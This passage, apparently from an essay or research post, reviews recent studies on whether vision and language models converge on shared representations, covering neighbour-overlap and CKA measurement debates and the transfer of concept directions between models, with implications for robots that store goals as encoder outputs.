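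It is also unclear how many human goals are natural in this sense. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the worked examples for being mostly things like gases, coins and dogs, and hardly ever "friendship" or "goodness". One reader commenting on the post doubts that even "chair" is natural, because chairs vary so much and may have little in common except that one person can sit on them. "Tidy" could have the same problem, since the main thing tidy kitchens share may be their owners' approval.

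### Do trained models arrive at the same concepts?

If good models tend to develop the same concepts, splits and merges should become rarer as encoders improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One of its arguments is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so more general models should differ less.

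Huh and colleagues tested the idea by giving pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then counting how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. But the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong or weak agreement. They also point out that robotics, the field where stored goals matter most, has no standard way of representing the state of the world.

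Some of the apparent convergence comes from how it is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks score higher partly by chance. Wider networks have more dimensions in which to match, and deeper ones have more layers from which researchers can pick the best match. To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores from shuffled pairs. One common measure, CKA, compares two models' complete tables of similarities between items. After the correction, its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while that of neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are coming to agree on which items are neighbours, but not on distances. Agreement on neighbours is therefore not enough for a robot that stops at a fixed distance from its goal.

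Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. When they searched 15 million items instead of 1,024, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In such a large collection, the nearest neighbours differ from one another only in details, which the two models arrange differently. Pairs of models that both handle images, or both handle text, still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. Replacing one image encoder with another therefore preserves more neighbours, but roughly four to six of the ten nearest still change.

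Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute parts of both criticisms. As a collection grows, each item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so the same test becomes stricter. This explains at least some of the drop. They also show that correcting the best match among many layers can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign. They think the studies disagree because their tests differ in strength, and that whether distances converge is still an open question.

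Shared design may also make models look alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 after training.

The newest evidence for convergence concerns how models use their internal vectors. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed the direction inside a model that most increases its tendency to produce each word. They then compared how 23 language models from five families arrange these directions. In late layers, the average similarity (CKA) was 0.78, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. The score was still 0.57 when they reset the intermediate layers to random weights, so design and vocabulary explain part of the similarity, but training clearly added to it.

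A single rotation, fitted on 6,000 words, also mapped the directions for 300 other words from one language model to another. It reproduced their effects on the second model's output 92% as well as the best linear map did. Murphy and Brostow also took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a model trained only on text and rotated it into a model that answers questions about pictures. The second model then answered that a photograph of a dog showed an elephant.

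The agreement was much weaker between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text. For these pairs, a rotated direction had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction, and two thirds of that effect also went to closely related classes. A transferred "beagle" direction might favour several breeds of dog and do little to single out beagles. Image encoders trained without labels or text showed no such alignment, and planners such as DINO-WM rely on such encoders.

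Even strong convergence wouldn't show that the shared concepts are the right ones. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise separates how much structure models share from how accurate that structure is. If the old and new encoders both give clean and greasy plates the same representation, the owner will still get greasy plates even though the encoders agree perfectly.
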